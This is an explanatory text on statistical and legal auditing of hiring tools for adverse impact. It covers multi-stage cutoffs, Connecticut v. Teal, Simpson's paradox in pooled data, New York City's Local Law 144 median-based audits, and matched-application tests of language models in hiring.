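The interview pair has a ratio of 0.82 when everyone takes it and 0.94 when only those who passed the ability pair do. Black applicants who clear the ability hurdle are further above their own group's average than white applicants who clear it are above theirs. Because ability and interview scores are correlated, the same is true in the interview, and the gap there shrinks from 0.23 standard deviations to about 0.07. An auditor who tested the interview on a general sample would therefore overstate the disparity it causes in use.

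The process has a better ratio when the high-gap tests come first, a result Sackett and colleagues call less intuitive. People who pass the first hurdle tend to score above average on the second as well, so taking the top half of them requires a higher cutoff, one that only about 40% of the original pool would clear. Whichever pair of tests comes second gets this stricter cutoff, and a strict cutoff lowers the ratio more on the test with the wider gap. The order hardly affects the quality of the people hired, whose average performance is 0.69 standard deviations above the mean with the ability pair first and 0.70 with it second. Sackett and colleagues warn against making this order a general rule, since the result depends on the tests and on who applies.

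Dependence between stages can do much more damage than this. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) study the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. They prove that a two-stage process can violate it to an arbitrary degree, even if each stage is fair when examined separately. In one of their examples, a company hires a team and later promotes its best performer. If two equally good candidates each have a 50% chance of being hired, but the company always hires the first alongside weaker colleagues and the second alongside stronger ones, only the first ever gets promoted. An auditor who checked the stages one by one would find nothing wrong, because the hiring stage gave the candidates equal chances and the promotion stage picked the best performer each time.

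### Where the strict cutoff goes

Employers often apply two cutoffs to the same score. In the running example, suppose the software rejects everyone below 42.2, and a recruiter then interviews only people who scored at least 67.8. The software's impact ratio is 0.87 and the recruiter's is 0.43, so the ratio for the whole process is 0.37. If the software had rejected everyone below 67.8, its ratio would have been 0.37 and the recruiter's would have been 1. The same people get interviews either way, but an audit of the software alone would flag only the second arrangement.

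When an employer uses two different tests, who is hired depends on which test has the strict cutoff. The example below assumes an ability test with a score gap of 0.8, an interview with a gap of 0.2, no correlation between the two within each group, and 10,000 applicants from each group. In both rows, the employer hires 500 members of group A.

| Share of group A that passes | Test ratio | Interview ratio | Overall ratio | Group B hires |
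|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 50%, interview 10% | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 147 |
| Test 10%, interview 50% | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 79 |

Group B gets nearly twice as many jobs when the test has the loose cutoff. But that arrangement requires 7,119 interviews instead of 1,187, so employers have a strong reason to use software for the strict cut, whatever the size of its score gap.

### Connecticut v. Teal

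A later hurdle can also offset the disparity from an earlier one. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state's welfare department required employees to pass a written exam to become permanent supervisors. It then chose 46 people from those who passed, based on their past work, their superiors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate / white rate |
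|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, of those who passed | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, of all candidates | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

Four Black women who had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years failed the exam and sued. The state made the promotions about a month before the trial and argued that the final result (the "bottom line") was so favourable to Black candidates that it was a complete defence. The trial court agreed, but the Supreme Court rejected the defence by five votes to four.

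Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, relied on the wording of Title VII, which forbids an employer to classify employees in ways that would deprive "any individual" of opportunities because of race. The four women had lost their chance at promotion by failing the exam, and the promotion of other Black candidates did not make up for that loss. The state could still win by proving that the exam was job-related, which no court had yet decided.

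Justice Powell argued in dissent that the women's only evidence was group statistics. If they could use the group's results to show that the exam had a disparate impact, he argued, the state should be able to use the group's results to show that the whole process had none. He predicted that employers would give up tests or hire by quota. His point about consistency is fair, since the four-fifths rule compares groups, not individuals. But a pass rate measures access to the next stage, and people who failed the exam could never reach the stage that made up the difference.

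According to the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court oral argument in *Connecticut et al. v. Winnie Teal et al* (1982), the employees' lawyer pointed to testimony that the state had lowered the pass mark from 70 to 65 to reduce the disparate impact. The state's lawyer described a second cutoff, under which managers could normally choose only from the top five score levels for one vacancy, plus one more level for each further vacancy. This cutoff excluded no one who had passed, because there were 46 vacancies and only 25 score levels among those who passed. With one vacancy, the effective cutoff would have been far above 65.

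Rock (1983), in *Employment Discrimination Law*, notes that the ruling applies at least where the hurdle is a pass-fail barrier. A "do not recommend" label that ends an application is such a barrier. It is less clear whether a score that recruiters weigh alongside other information counts as one.

Under their own bottom-line policy, the federal agencies looked at the separate hurdles only if the whole process had an adverse impact. Brennan treated this as a policy about which employers the agencies would pursue, with no bearing on an individual's claim. The policy would flag the process with three ratios of 0.90. *Teal* does little to help applicants in that process, because an applicant who sues must identify the practice that caused the disparity, and none of the three hurdles has a ratio below 0.80.

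### Two jobs in one table

Pooling jobs can also hide a disparity. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse job that is easy to get and an analyst job that is hard to get.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 160 of 200 pass (80%) | 180 of 300 pass (60%) | 0.75 |
| Analyst | 90 of 300 pass (30%) | 40 of 200 pass (20%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 250 of 500 pass (50%) | 220 of 500 pass (44%) | 0.88 |

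The pass rates in each job fail the four-fifths rule and differ significantly on the z-test, but the combined rates satisfy the rule and do not differ significantly. A group's combined pass rate is the average of its rates in the two jobs, weighted by the share of its applications that went to each. Group B sent 60% of its applications to the easier job, compared with 40% for group A, which raises group B's average.

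If group B had sent 80% of its applications to the warehouse and group A had sent 20%, the combined pass rates would have been 52% for group B and 40% for group A. Group B would then have a lower pass rate in both jobs but a higher one overall. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*. Pooling can also create a disparity that exists in neither job. If both groups passed at 80% for the warehouse and 30% for the analyst job, the same pattern of applications would give combined rates of 70% for group B and 40% for group A.

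An auditor can keep the large sample without mixing the jobs by using the *Mantel–Haenszel* test. If group membership made no difference, group B would have about 204 warehouse passes (68% of 300, using the job's overall pass rate) and 52 analyst passes (26% of 200). It has 180 and 40, a total shortfall of 36. The standard deviation of the total expected from chance is about 7, so the shortfall is about 5.1 standard deviations. The pooled z-test on the same 1,000 applications gives only 1.9 standard deviations.

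### 1,746 positions from one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues had the data to show how much pooling hides in practice. They applied pymetrics' cutoff of 0.5 to all the company records described at the start, which cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions.

Pooled across all positions, the impact ratio is 0.90 for Black applicants, 0.91 for Asian applicants and 0.97 for Hispanic applicants. Researchers from pymetrics also found no ratio below 0.80 in an earlier analysis of pooled results. Bommasani and colleagues object to pooling because the federal guidelines assess adverse impact job by job. They give the example of a system that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, whose combined figures could look perfectly balanced.

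They therefore tested each position separately, including only those where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. A position counted as having adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was significant in a z-test.

| Group | Positions tested | Flagged, uncorrected | Flagged, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
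| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, 11,513 more of their applications would have been recommended. The corresponding figure for Asian applicants is 29,320.

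The share of applications is much higher than the share of positions partly because the significance test detects gaps more easily in positions with more applicants. The flagged positions received about 490 applications each from Black applicants, compared with roughly 170 for the others, so the test probably missed similar gaps in some of the smaller positions.

Even grouping positions by occupation hid most of the disparities. Average ratios fell below 0.80 only in architecture and engineering, where they were 0.65 for Black applicants (eight positions) and 0.79 for Asian applicants (ten positions). Disparities by sex were rare. After correction, 17 positions had adverse impact on women and one on men.

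Pymetrics tries to remove adverse impact from each model before clients use it, and outside researchers funded by the company confirmed this for seven models. The flagged positions therefore suggest that the people who applied differed from those in the company's test data.

### Correcting for hundreds of tests

The corrected column matters because a test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 39 of 772 positions even if none had a real gap. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the share of false alarms among the flagged positions rather than among all positions tested.

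The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With ten positions and a 5% limit, she compares the smallest with 0.005, the second with 0.010, and so on up to 0.05. She finds the last p-value that is at or below its limit, and flags that position and every one before it. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040, and the rest are above 0.05. She would flag five positions without the correction but flags only three with it, because 0.030 is above the fourth limit of 0.020 and 0.040 is above the fifth limit of 0.025.

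If the method works as intended, at most about 5% of the flags are false on average, or about four of the 82 positions flagged for Black applicants. The true number may be somewhat higher because each test compares a group with whichever group did best in that position. Choosing the comparison group after seeing the results exaggerates the gap, especially when the groups are small.

Which column to use depends on the purpose. Someone estimating how common adverse impact is across a vendor's clients needs the corrected results. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected results may be equally relevant to enforcement, because the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate. A rejected applicant who sues one employer is testing only one position, so the other 771 have little bearing on her case.

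### Who is missing from the count

Roughly 60% of applicants in the data have no recorded race, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may collect it. The 10.6% is therefore a share of the 772 positions that Bommasani and colleagues could test for Black applicants, and it excludes the other 974.

The minimum of 30 applicants, taken from EEOC guidance, is also low for a significance test. If 30 applicants divide evenly between two groups and 9 of 15 pass in one, the difference is significant under a z-test only if 3 or fewer pass in the other, an impact ratio of 0.33 or lower. Many of the smaller positions in the table therefore had little chance of being flagged.

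Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate the total amount of adverse impact, since they could not count affected applicants who did not report their race or positions where too few applicants did. They are right about the totals, but the percentage of positions with adverse impact could be too high or too low, because nobody knows whether applicants who reported their race passed at the same rates as those who did not.

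### Rejection across employers

Testing each position separately can still miss a pattern that appears only when the same person applies to several. If decisions were independent and every position rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would fail all four screens. In the pymetrics data, 10% did. That 10% also exceeded a baseline that Bommasani and colleagues built from each position's own rejection rate. They attribute the excess to employers relying on the same vendor, which reuses an applicant's game play.

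Their supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. They compare the result with an experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and rejections matched what would be expected if each company decided independently. But the researchers designed the applications to be equally appealing, so none came from weak candidates whom every employer would tend to reject. Real applicants differ in quality, so even employers with unrelated screens would tend to reject some of the same people.

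In a simulation, Pymetrics scored 939 randomly chosen applicants on 495 of its models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. People usually apply to a narrower range of jobs, so Bommasani and colleagues also sampled only from models that shared applicants with the ones each person had actually faced. In this narrower simulation, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection by every model below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

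### The cutoff that nobody tested

All these results use a cutoff of 0.5. Bommasani and colleagues left aside the stricter tiers that some clients used because they were studying rejections. Using a single cutoff also matched how pymetrics publishes its own results and followed the company's advice to them.

The count of flagged positions can therefore miss disparities at clients that contact only the top tier. A position that recommends 58.3% of the most successful group and 49.6% of another has a ratio of 0.85, which passes the four-fifths check. The same normal-curve calculation gives a ratio of about 0.66 for a top tier containing 10% of the most successful group.

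## Which cutoffs existing audits test

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers to have their automated hiring tools audited for bias. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law of its kind in the world. For tools that score applicants, the city requires auditors to compare groups using the sample's median score as the cutoff, whatever cutoff the employer uses.

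New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The Council left the details to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP).

### An audit at the median

DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out two calculations for independent auditors. If a tool selects candidates or sorts them into classes, the impact ratio compares the groups' selection rates. If the tool gives scores, the ratio compares the groups' *scoring rates*, the share of each group's members who scored above the median for the whole sample. An audit must calculate the impact ratio by sex, by race and ethnicity (seven categories), and for the 14 combinations of the two.

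A cutoff at the median passes about half of the sample. The table shows what happens if a recruiter uses the same scores to pick the top tenth, assuming the scores are normally distributed with equal spreads.

| Score gap (*d*) | Who is in the sample | Ratio at the median | Ratio for the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Almost all group A | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | Equal numbers of A and B | 0.67 | 0.41 |
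| 0.2 | Almost all group A | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | Equal numbers of A and B | 0.85 | 0.70 |

A tool with a score gap of 0.2 satisfies the four-fifths rule in the audit but fails it when the recruiter uses it. A tool that just reaches a ratio of 0.80 at the median has a ratio of about 0.6 when only the top tenth pass. The audit can also overstate the disparity. With a gap of 0.5, an employer who passes 90% of group A has a ratio of 0.87 in practice but may have to publish one of 0.62.

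Coarse scores also complicate the audit because the rule counts only people above the median. In the earlier example with scores rounded to the nearest ten, the median is 50, so the audit tests a cutoff of 60 and reports a ratio of 0.62, but an employer who passes everyone rated 50 or higher has a ratio of 0.82. If more than half of the applicants receive the top rating, nobody scores above the median, so every group's selection rate is zero and the ratio is undefined.

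The selection-rate calculation avoids these problems when a tool labels applicants, because it tests a cutoff that somebody has set. As written, the rule requires a separate calculation for each label in a tool with red, yellow and green labels, which would cover the stricter cutoff between yellow and green. But if the tool only ranks people and a recruiter reads down the list until her schedule is full, the audit uses the median score as its cutoff, and nobody tests the cutoff that decided who got an interview. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also don't specify whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it.

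DCWP's first draft had auditors compare average scores instead of using the median. In the running example, this gives a ratio of 50/55, or 0.91. Averages are a worse test because adding 100 points to everyone's score would raise the ratio to 0.97 without changing who gets hired.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues at Holistic AI, a company that audits hiring tools, criticise both versions in *Local Law 144* (2023). In one of their examples, two groups have the same average but different spreads, so the ratio at the median is exactly 1 however much the spreads differ. The ratio at the median is also 1 in the earlier example with standard deviations of 10 and 13, although it was 0.54 at a cutoff of 70.

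They also tested the median as a cutoff on real data from a recruitment company that scored candidates from 0 to 100 and passed those above 50. The data covered 77,460 candidates and ten models the company had trained. They checked each model by gender and by ethnicity, making 20 comparisons. In four of these, switching from the company's cutoff to the median changed the four-fifths rule result for at least one group.

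| Model and group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the real cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, Black candidates | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| Model 2, Asian candidates | 0.799 | 0.912 |
| Model 3, two or more races | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| Model 5, two or more races | 0.879 | 0.775 |

Testing at the median missed a violation in three cases and found one in the fourth that did not appear at the real cutoff. The difference for model 1 is trivial, but the others are about 0.10. Filippi and colleagues had expected little difference because a cutoff of 50 is in the middle of the scale. The differences could be much larger for an employer who takes only the top few per cent.

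They propose two measures that combine the ratios at all possible cutoffs, but they recommend testing the employer's own cutoff when the auditor knows it. The city's rule could have required this. It requires employers to publish the source of the data, the number of applicants and each group's rate, among other things, but not the cutoff.

### Whose data, and how much

An auditor must normally use historical data, meaning records from the tool's actual use. Several employers can rely on one audit of pooled records if each has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The rule sets no minimum contribution. Suppose one client's screen passed 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B, a ratio of 0.60. If the vendor adds these 200 people to a pool with 50,000 applicants from each group and a ratio of 0.90, the pooled ratio is still 0.90, and the client can rely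 on it.

The pooled records don't have to come from similar jobs either, according to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An auditor could combine the warehouse and analyst jobs from the earlier example and report a ratio of 0.88, although the ratios within the two jobs were 0.75 and 0.67. Pooling hid disparities in the same way in the pymetrics records.

If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit", the employer may use test data instead. DCWP has not defined that phrase, which is hard to define because significance is a property of a result. A tool that treats two groups identically will seldom produce a significant difference, however many people it scores. For test data, DCWP requires only an explanation of where the data came from and why the auditor needed them.

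Auditors leave applicants who don't report their race or sex out of the calculations, because the city forbids inferring either. The summary must include the number left out. For a vendor like pymetrics, where about 60% of applicants had no recorded race, the audit would cover a minority of the people the tool scored.

The rule lets an auditor leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, if the summary gives the category's size and rate and explains the omission. DCWP added this exception after public comments on its second draft. But a ratio's reliability depends mostly on the number of people in the group, not on the group's share of the pool. In a sample of 100,000, an auditor may leave out the ratio for a group of 1,900, although 388 applicants per group are enough to detect a ratio of 0.80 when half of the larger group passes.

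In a small sample, categories that meet the 2% limit can still be too small to give reliable ratios. DCWP illustrates its rule with a made-up tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Two of the 14 combined categories, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men and women, have four applicants each, or 2.4% of the sample, so both are included. Three of the four men score above the median, and their 75% rate ties for the highest in the table. Measured against that rate, ten of the 14 categories have ratios below 0.80, the lowest being 0.33 for Asian women.

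Chance could easily produce a table like this. If every category had a true scoring rate of 50%, there would be a 53% chance that one or both of those four-person categories had at least three people score above the median. The highest rate would then be at least 75%, so every category with a rate below 60% would have an impact ratio under 0.80.

DCWP's other illustration uses a larger sample of about 2,600 applicants pooled from several employers. Only one of its ratios is below 0.80, the 0.789 for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in this group, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Because the group makes up 0.7% of the sample, the auditor could leave its ratio out of the summary, and all the remaining ratios would satisfy the four-fifths rule. The same illustration gives a ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants, with 170 of 390 selected, compared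 with 412 of 797 white applicants. That difference is 2.6 standard errors, so it is statistically significant, but DCWP's rule does not require an auditor to calculate this.

### No failing mark

An employer can comply with the law even if an auditor finds its tool outside the four-fifths range. DCWP's answers confirm that the law requires no specific action when results suggest a disparate impact, although other discrimination laws still apply. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), which draws on an audit firm's work in New York, criticises the lack of a required response. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, where people can report employers, covers missing audits, summaries and notices, but not bad ratios.

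The Council seems to have expected that if audits were public, applicants could avoid employers with bad results and employers would want better tools. That can only happen if employers publish their audits. In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

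These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different obligations, and outsiders cannot tell which employers the law covers. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They contacted the employers and received 26 replies, 23 of which said the law did not apply.

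The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had examined the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% never reached DCWP. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, and its plans include interviewing employers and watching demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

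Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November client note, describes a more aggressive DCWP with more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Stricter enforcement would produce more published audits, but under the 2023 rule they would still test scoring tools at the median.

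### Changing only the name

An impact ratio cannot show whether a gap between groups comes from a biased tool or from a difference in qualifications. One commenter on the city's draft rules, in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, objected that the audit treats every difference in scores between groups as bias. Researchers avoid this problem by using *matched applications*, copies of one application that differ only in details that suggest race or sex. Social scientists have tested human employers this way for decades.

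Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each teaching application, varying the applicant's implied race and sex. They removed names, titles, pronouns, colleges and mentions of a spouse. They then inserted one of three similar Texas universities and one of 20 names from North Carolina's voter register that were strongly associated with the intended race and sex. To check that the models noticed these signals, the researchers asked them to state each applicant's race and sex. The answers usually matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time.

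Matching makes small effects easier to detect because both copies of an application have the same qualifications. Suppose a tool takes two points off one group's scores in the running example, where the standard deviation is 10. Detecting that takes about 390 people per group with unrelated applicants, but only about 20 matched pairs if random differences between the two copies' scores have a standard deviation of three points.

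A matched audit still needs a cutoff to report an impact ratio. The two-point penalty is a score gap of 0.2, so the audit's conclusion would again depend on whether half of the favoured copies pass or only a tenth.

Matched applications cannot detect a gap caused by anything the researcher did not vary. Suppose a tool takes 10 points off anyone with a year missing from their work history, which applies to 10% of group A and 40% of group B, and the groups' scores are otherwise identical. Changing the name on an application does not affect its score, so the ratio in a matched audit is 1.00 at every cutoff. Among real applicants, the ratio is 0.78 at a cutoff of 55 and 0.70 at 70. Whether the deduction is justified depends on whether a missing year predicts poor performance, which neither kind of audit measures.

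Gaebler and colleagues make a similar point about a model that removes names before scoring applicants. It would pass a matched audit based on names, but group membership could still affect its scores through other details. In their data, a simple statistical model could predict race and sex quite accurately from applications they had already redacted. An applicant's previous jobs or way of speaking can be enough to reveal group membership.

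*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) applies the idea to individual decisions. The method resets an applicant's protected traits and their close proxies to those of the favoured group, rescores the application, and flags the decision if the new score crosses the cutoff. The distance to the cutoff is essential because an applicant far below it can lose many points without any change in the outcome, while one near it can fail because of a single point. A simpler score that ignored this distance was worse than guessing at finding the affected decisions. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio, but not to 0.80, because traits that the method treated as merit also differed between groups. Barach used census income records and criminal risk scores, so the size of the improvement may differ in hiring.

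### Recent tests of language models

*AgentFairBench*, the source of the single ratio of 0.774 among 34 combinations of model and task, is a matched audit that gives a model 24 invented candidate profiles, each under six kinds of name (white, Black or Hispanic, and male or female). The model decides whether to advance each candidate and also scores them from 0 to 100. The benchmark never sets a cutoff on the score.

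The ratio of 0.774 comes from 24 of 48 decisions in favour of names typical of white men and 31 of 48 in favour of names typical of Black women. If each of the six groups had instead been 48 unrelated people with a true pass rate of 57%, the lowest rate would have fallen below 80% of the highest about three times in four by chance alone. This small sample is informative only because the matched design removes the differences between candidates.

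Comparing scores reveals disparities that comparing decisions can miss. In four hiring combinations, the differences between the groups' scores were statistically significant, and names typical of white men scored lowest, between 1.4 and 2.7 points behind the best-scoring group. Only one of the four had an impact ratio below four-fifths, at 0.774. The others had ratios of 0.88, 0.94 and 0.97, so an auditor applying the four-fifths rule to the decisions alone would have missed them. The direction was less consistent elsewhere. In a near-significant result for Anthropic's Haiku, names typical of Black men scored lowest.

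*AgentFairBench* also corrects a mistake in its first draft, which had treated the range of scores across six groups as evidence of bias because it was 2.4 times the difference between two runs of the same model. But with normally distributed noise and no bias, a range across six groups averages 2.25 times the difference between two. For New York's 14 combinations of sex and race, the figure would be about 3 if the groups were equal in size, so a wide range in a published audit is weaker evidence of bias than it looks.

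*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), a much larger study, found disparities in similar directions. It tested 29 language models on invented candidates for 177 occupations. When candidates were otherwise identical, models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than men, Black candidates 8% more often than white candidates, and disabled candidates 6% less often than those without a disability. In earlier experiments with human employers, Black candidates received 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white candidates, and disabled candidates 41% fewer.

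The models' impact ratios are 0.89 for men, 0.92 for white candidates and 0.94 for disabled candidates, all of which satisfy the four-fifths rule. Wang and colleagues found no significant interaction between the three effects, so the ratios can be multiplied. This gives white men a ratio of 0.82 compared with Black women, and disabled white men a ratio of 0.77 compared with Black women without a disability, which is below the four-fifths threshold. New York's audit would not report the 0.77 because it does not cover disability. All these ratios compare hiring rates at whatever strictness the models applied, and a more selective employer could get lower ones.

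The same study found only small differences between groups before the models were trained to follow instructions. That training increased the advantage for women and for Black candidates about fivefold. New York accepts audits up to a year old, so a vendor that switches to a newly trained model after an audit may be using a tool with quite different gaps between groups.

### Choosing a result that passes

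A vendor that wants a favorable audit result in New York can make several legitimate choices after looking at the data.

The choice of cutoff has the largest effect on an audit's result. In the running example, a vendor who labels applicants scoring 46 or more "recommended" passes about 74% of them and reports an impact ratio of 0.80. Recruiters can then start at the top of the recommended list and stop after the first tenth, where the ratio is about 0.4. In that case, the audit is accurate for the cutoff of 46, but that cutoff had little effect on who got an interview.

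The period an audit covers also affects its result, and DCWP lets employers limit the data to certain dates or regions if the audit explains why. Suppose the true selection rates are 50% and 35%, a ratio of 0.70, and 100 people from each group apply every quarter. An audit of the whole year has about a 6% chance of showing a ratio of 0.80 or more. An audit of a single quarter has about a 21% chance. The chance that at least one of the four quarters reaches 0.80 is about 62%, so an employer that looks at all four and finds a reason to use the best one is about ten times as likely to pass as one that audits the whole year.

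Similarly, a vendor can add jobs or clients to the pool until the ratio improves. An employer that still fails can choose not to publish the report. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for this at about $547,500 a year, while a lawsuit that uses a published ratio as evidence could cost far more.

The best evidence of selection is about which audits get published. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.80. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.80 for two groups before Wright and colleagues' students began their search. The reason is unknown, and the employer may simply have stopped using the tool.

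Selective publication is only one possible reason for so few low ratios. Many vendors adjust their models until they satisfy the four-fifths rule, and pooling jobs can raise the ratios without any intent to mislead. The 2% exception also removes some of the ratios most likely to be extreme. Employers used it to leave out 20% of the ratios, mostly those of indigenous groups.

There is much less evidence that anyone has chosen an audit's cutoff to get a pass. The clearest examples of employers moving a cutoff because of the ratio involve written exams, such as the Memphis police test described earlier, but Memphis actually used the lower mark. New York's rule makes it possible to have a good ratio at one cutoff and hire at another. To detect this, an outsider would need the scores or the number of people interviewed from each group.

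## An audit across all cutoffs, worked through

An auditor who has every applicant's score can calculate the impact ratio at any cutoff, including ones the employer has never used. Suppose 400 members of group A and 100 members of group B apply for one job. As in the running example, group A's scores average 55 and group B's average 50, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. The counts below are the expected numbers under the two bell curves, rounded to whole people.

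### Three verdicts on the same scores

Three auditors examine this employer, and each looks at a single cutoff.

| | Cutoff 67.8 | Cutoff 55 | Cutoff 42.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A passes | 40 of 400 | 200 of 400 | 360 of 400 |
| Group B passes | 4 of 100 | 31 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| Impact ratio | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.15–1.09 | 0.46–0.84 | 0.78–0.97 |
| p-value (z-test) | 0.058 | 0.0007 | 0.001 |
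| Likely report | Not significant | Adverse impact | Passes the four-fifths rule |

A ratio of 0.37 at the 67.8 cutoff would require 3.7 people to pass, which is impossible. Switching tests doesn't give the first auditor a significant result at the 0.05 level, since Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.074 and the mid-p version gives 0.061. The third auditor finds a significant difference but a ratio above 0.80. A fourth auditor, following New York's median rule, would use a cutoff of about 54 and publish a ratio of 0.64.

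The score gap is the same in all these reports. It is 0.50, and its standard error is

√[1/*n*A + 1/*n*B + *d*²/(2(*n*A + *n*B))] = 0.113,

which gives a 95% interval from 0.28 to 0.72. If the groups had equal averages, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 100,000 audits. The first auditor missed it because a z-test at 67.8 had only about an even chance of detecting it.

### The scores and the cutoffs in use

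A better audit starts with the raw scores, each listed with the applicant's group, job and application date. The auditor doesn't need the model. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) describes a way to bound group disparities using only a held-out set of records.

The auditor also needs every cutoff that affected an applicant, such as the vendor's default and the borders between tiers. If a recruiter read down a ranked list, the lowest score among the applicants she contacted is a reasonable estimate of her cutoff. The auditor can check each cutoff by applying it to the scores and comparing the result with the employer's record of who passed. Any mismatch means someone overrode the software or the cutoff changed.

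Employers may already have done part of this audit. Sackett and colleagues mention that some calculate adverse impact on a "what if" basis as scores come in, to help decide where to set the cutoff.

### The curve and its band

Next, the auditor plots the impact ratio against the cutoff. These are seven points on that curve, with two kinds of uncertainty range.

| Cutoff | Impact ratio | 95% interval for this cutoff alone | 95% band for all cutoffs at once |
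|---|---|---|---|
| 42.2 | 0.87 | 0.78–0.97 | 0.73–1.03 |
| 45 | 0.82 | 0.71–0.94 | 0.66–1.02 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.59–0.89 | 0.52–1.00 |
| 55 | 0.62 | 0.46–0.84 | 0.38–1.00 |
| 60 | 0.52 | 0.32–0.83 | 0.25–1.09 |
| 65 | 0.44 | 0.21–0.94 | 0.14–1.43 |
| 67.8 | 0.40 | 0.15–1.09 | 0.08–1.91 |

If an auditor chose the cutoff before seeing the data, the interval for that single cutoff misses the true ratio 5% of the time. An auditor who looks along the whole curve and reports the worst point has many chances to be misled. Goldman and Kaplan (2017), in *Comparing distributions by multiple testing across quantiles or CDF values*, note that separate 5% tests across two identical distributions can produce a false difference somewhere 30% of the time. The wider band allows for this because 95% of such bands contain the true ratio at every cutoff in the range.

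How much wider the band must be depends on how closely the estimates at different cutoffs move together. Everyone who passes at 55 also passes at 50, so the two estimates share much of the same luck. For the logarithm of the impact ratio, the correlation between the errors at two cutoffs is

√(variance at the lower cutoff / variance at the higher cutoff).

That is 0.67 for cutoffs of 50 and 55, but only 0.11 for 42.2 and 67.8. Over the whole range, the band has to extend about 3.05 standard deviations either way instead of 1.96. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, would need 3.09 standard deviations even if it covered only the 25 whole-number cutoffs in the range.

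With this band, the ratio barely stays below 1, and only at cutoffs between about 50 and 54. The difference in average scores is much clearer, so the auditor should use the averages to judge whether a gap exists and the band to judge how large the ratio could be at each cutoff.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest difference in pass rates at any cutoff, can also be used to test every cutoff. Goldman and Kaplan prove that this keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%. In this audit, the test flags every cutoff where the pass rates differ by more than 15.2 percentage points, roughly those from 45 to 60. It cannot flag a cutoff of 67.8, where the difference is at most 10 points.

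This weakness at the extremes is severe. In an example from Goldman and Kaplan, 20 observations should all lie between 0 and 1, yet the test does not reject at the 10% level even if five of them exceed a million. Their procedure spreads its sensitivity evenly across the distribution, so it better suits employers with strict cutoffs. But it assumes continuous scores, so it would flag too few differences on a 1-to-5 scale.

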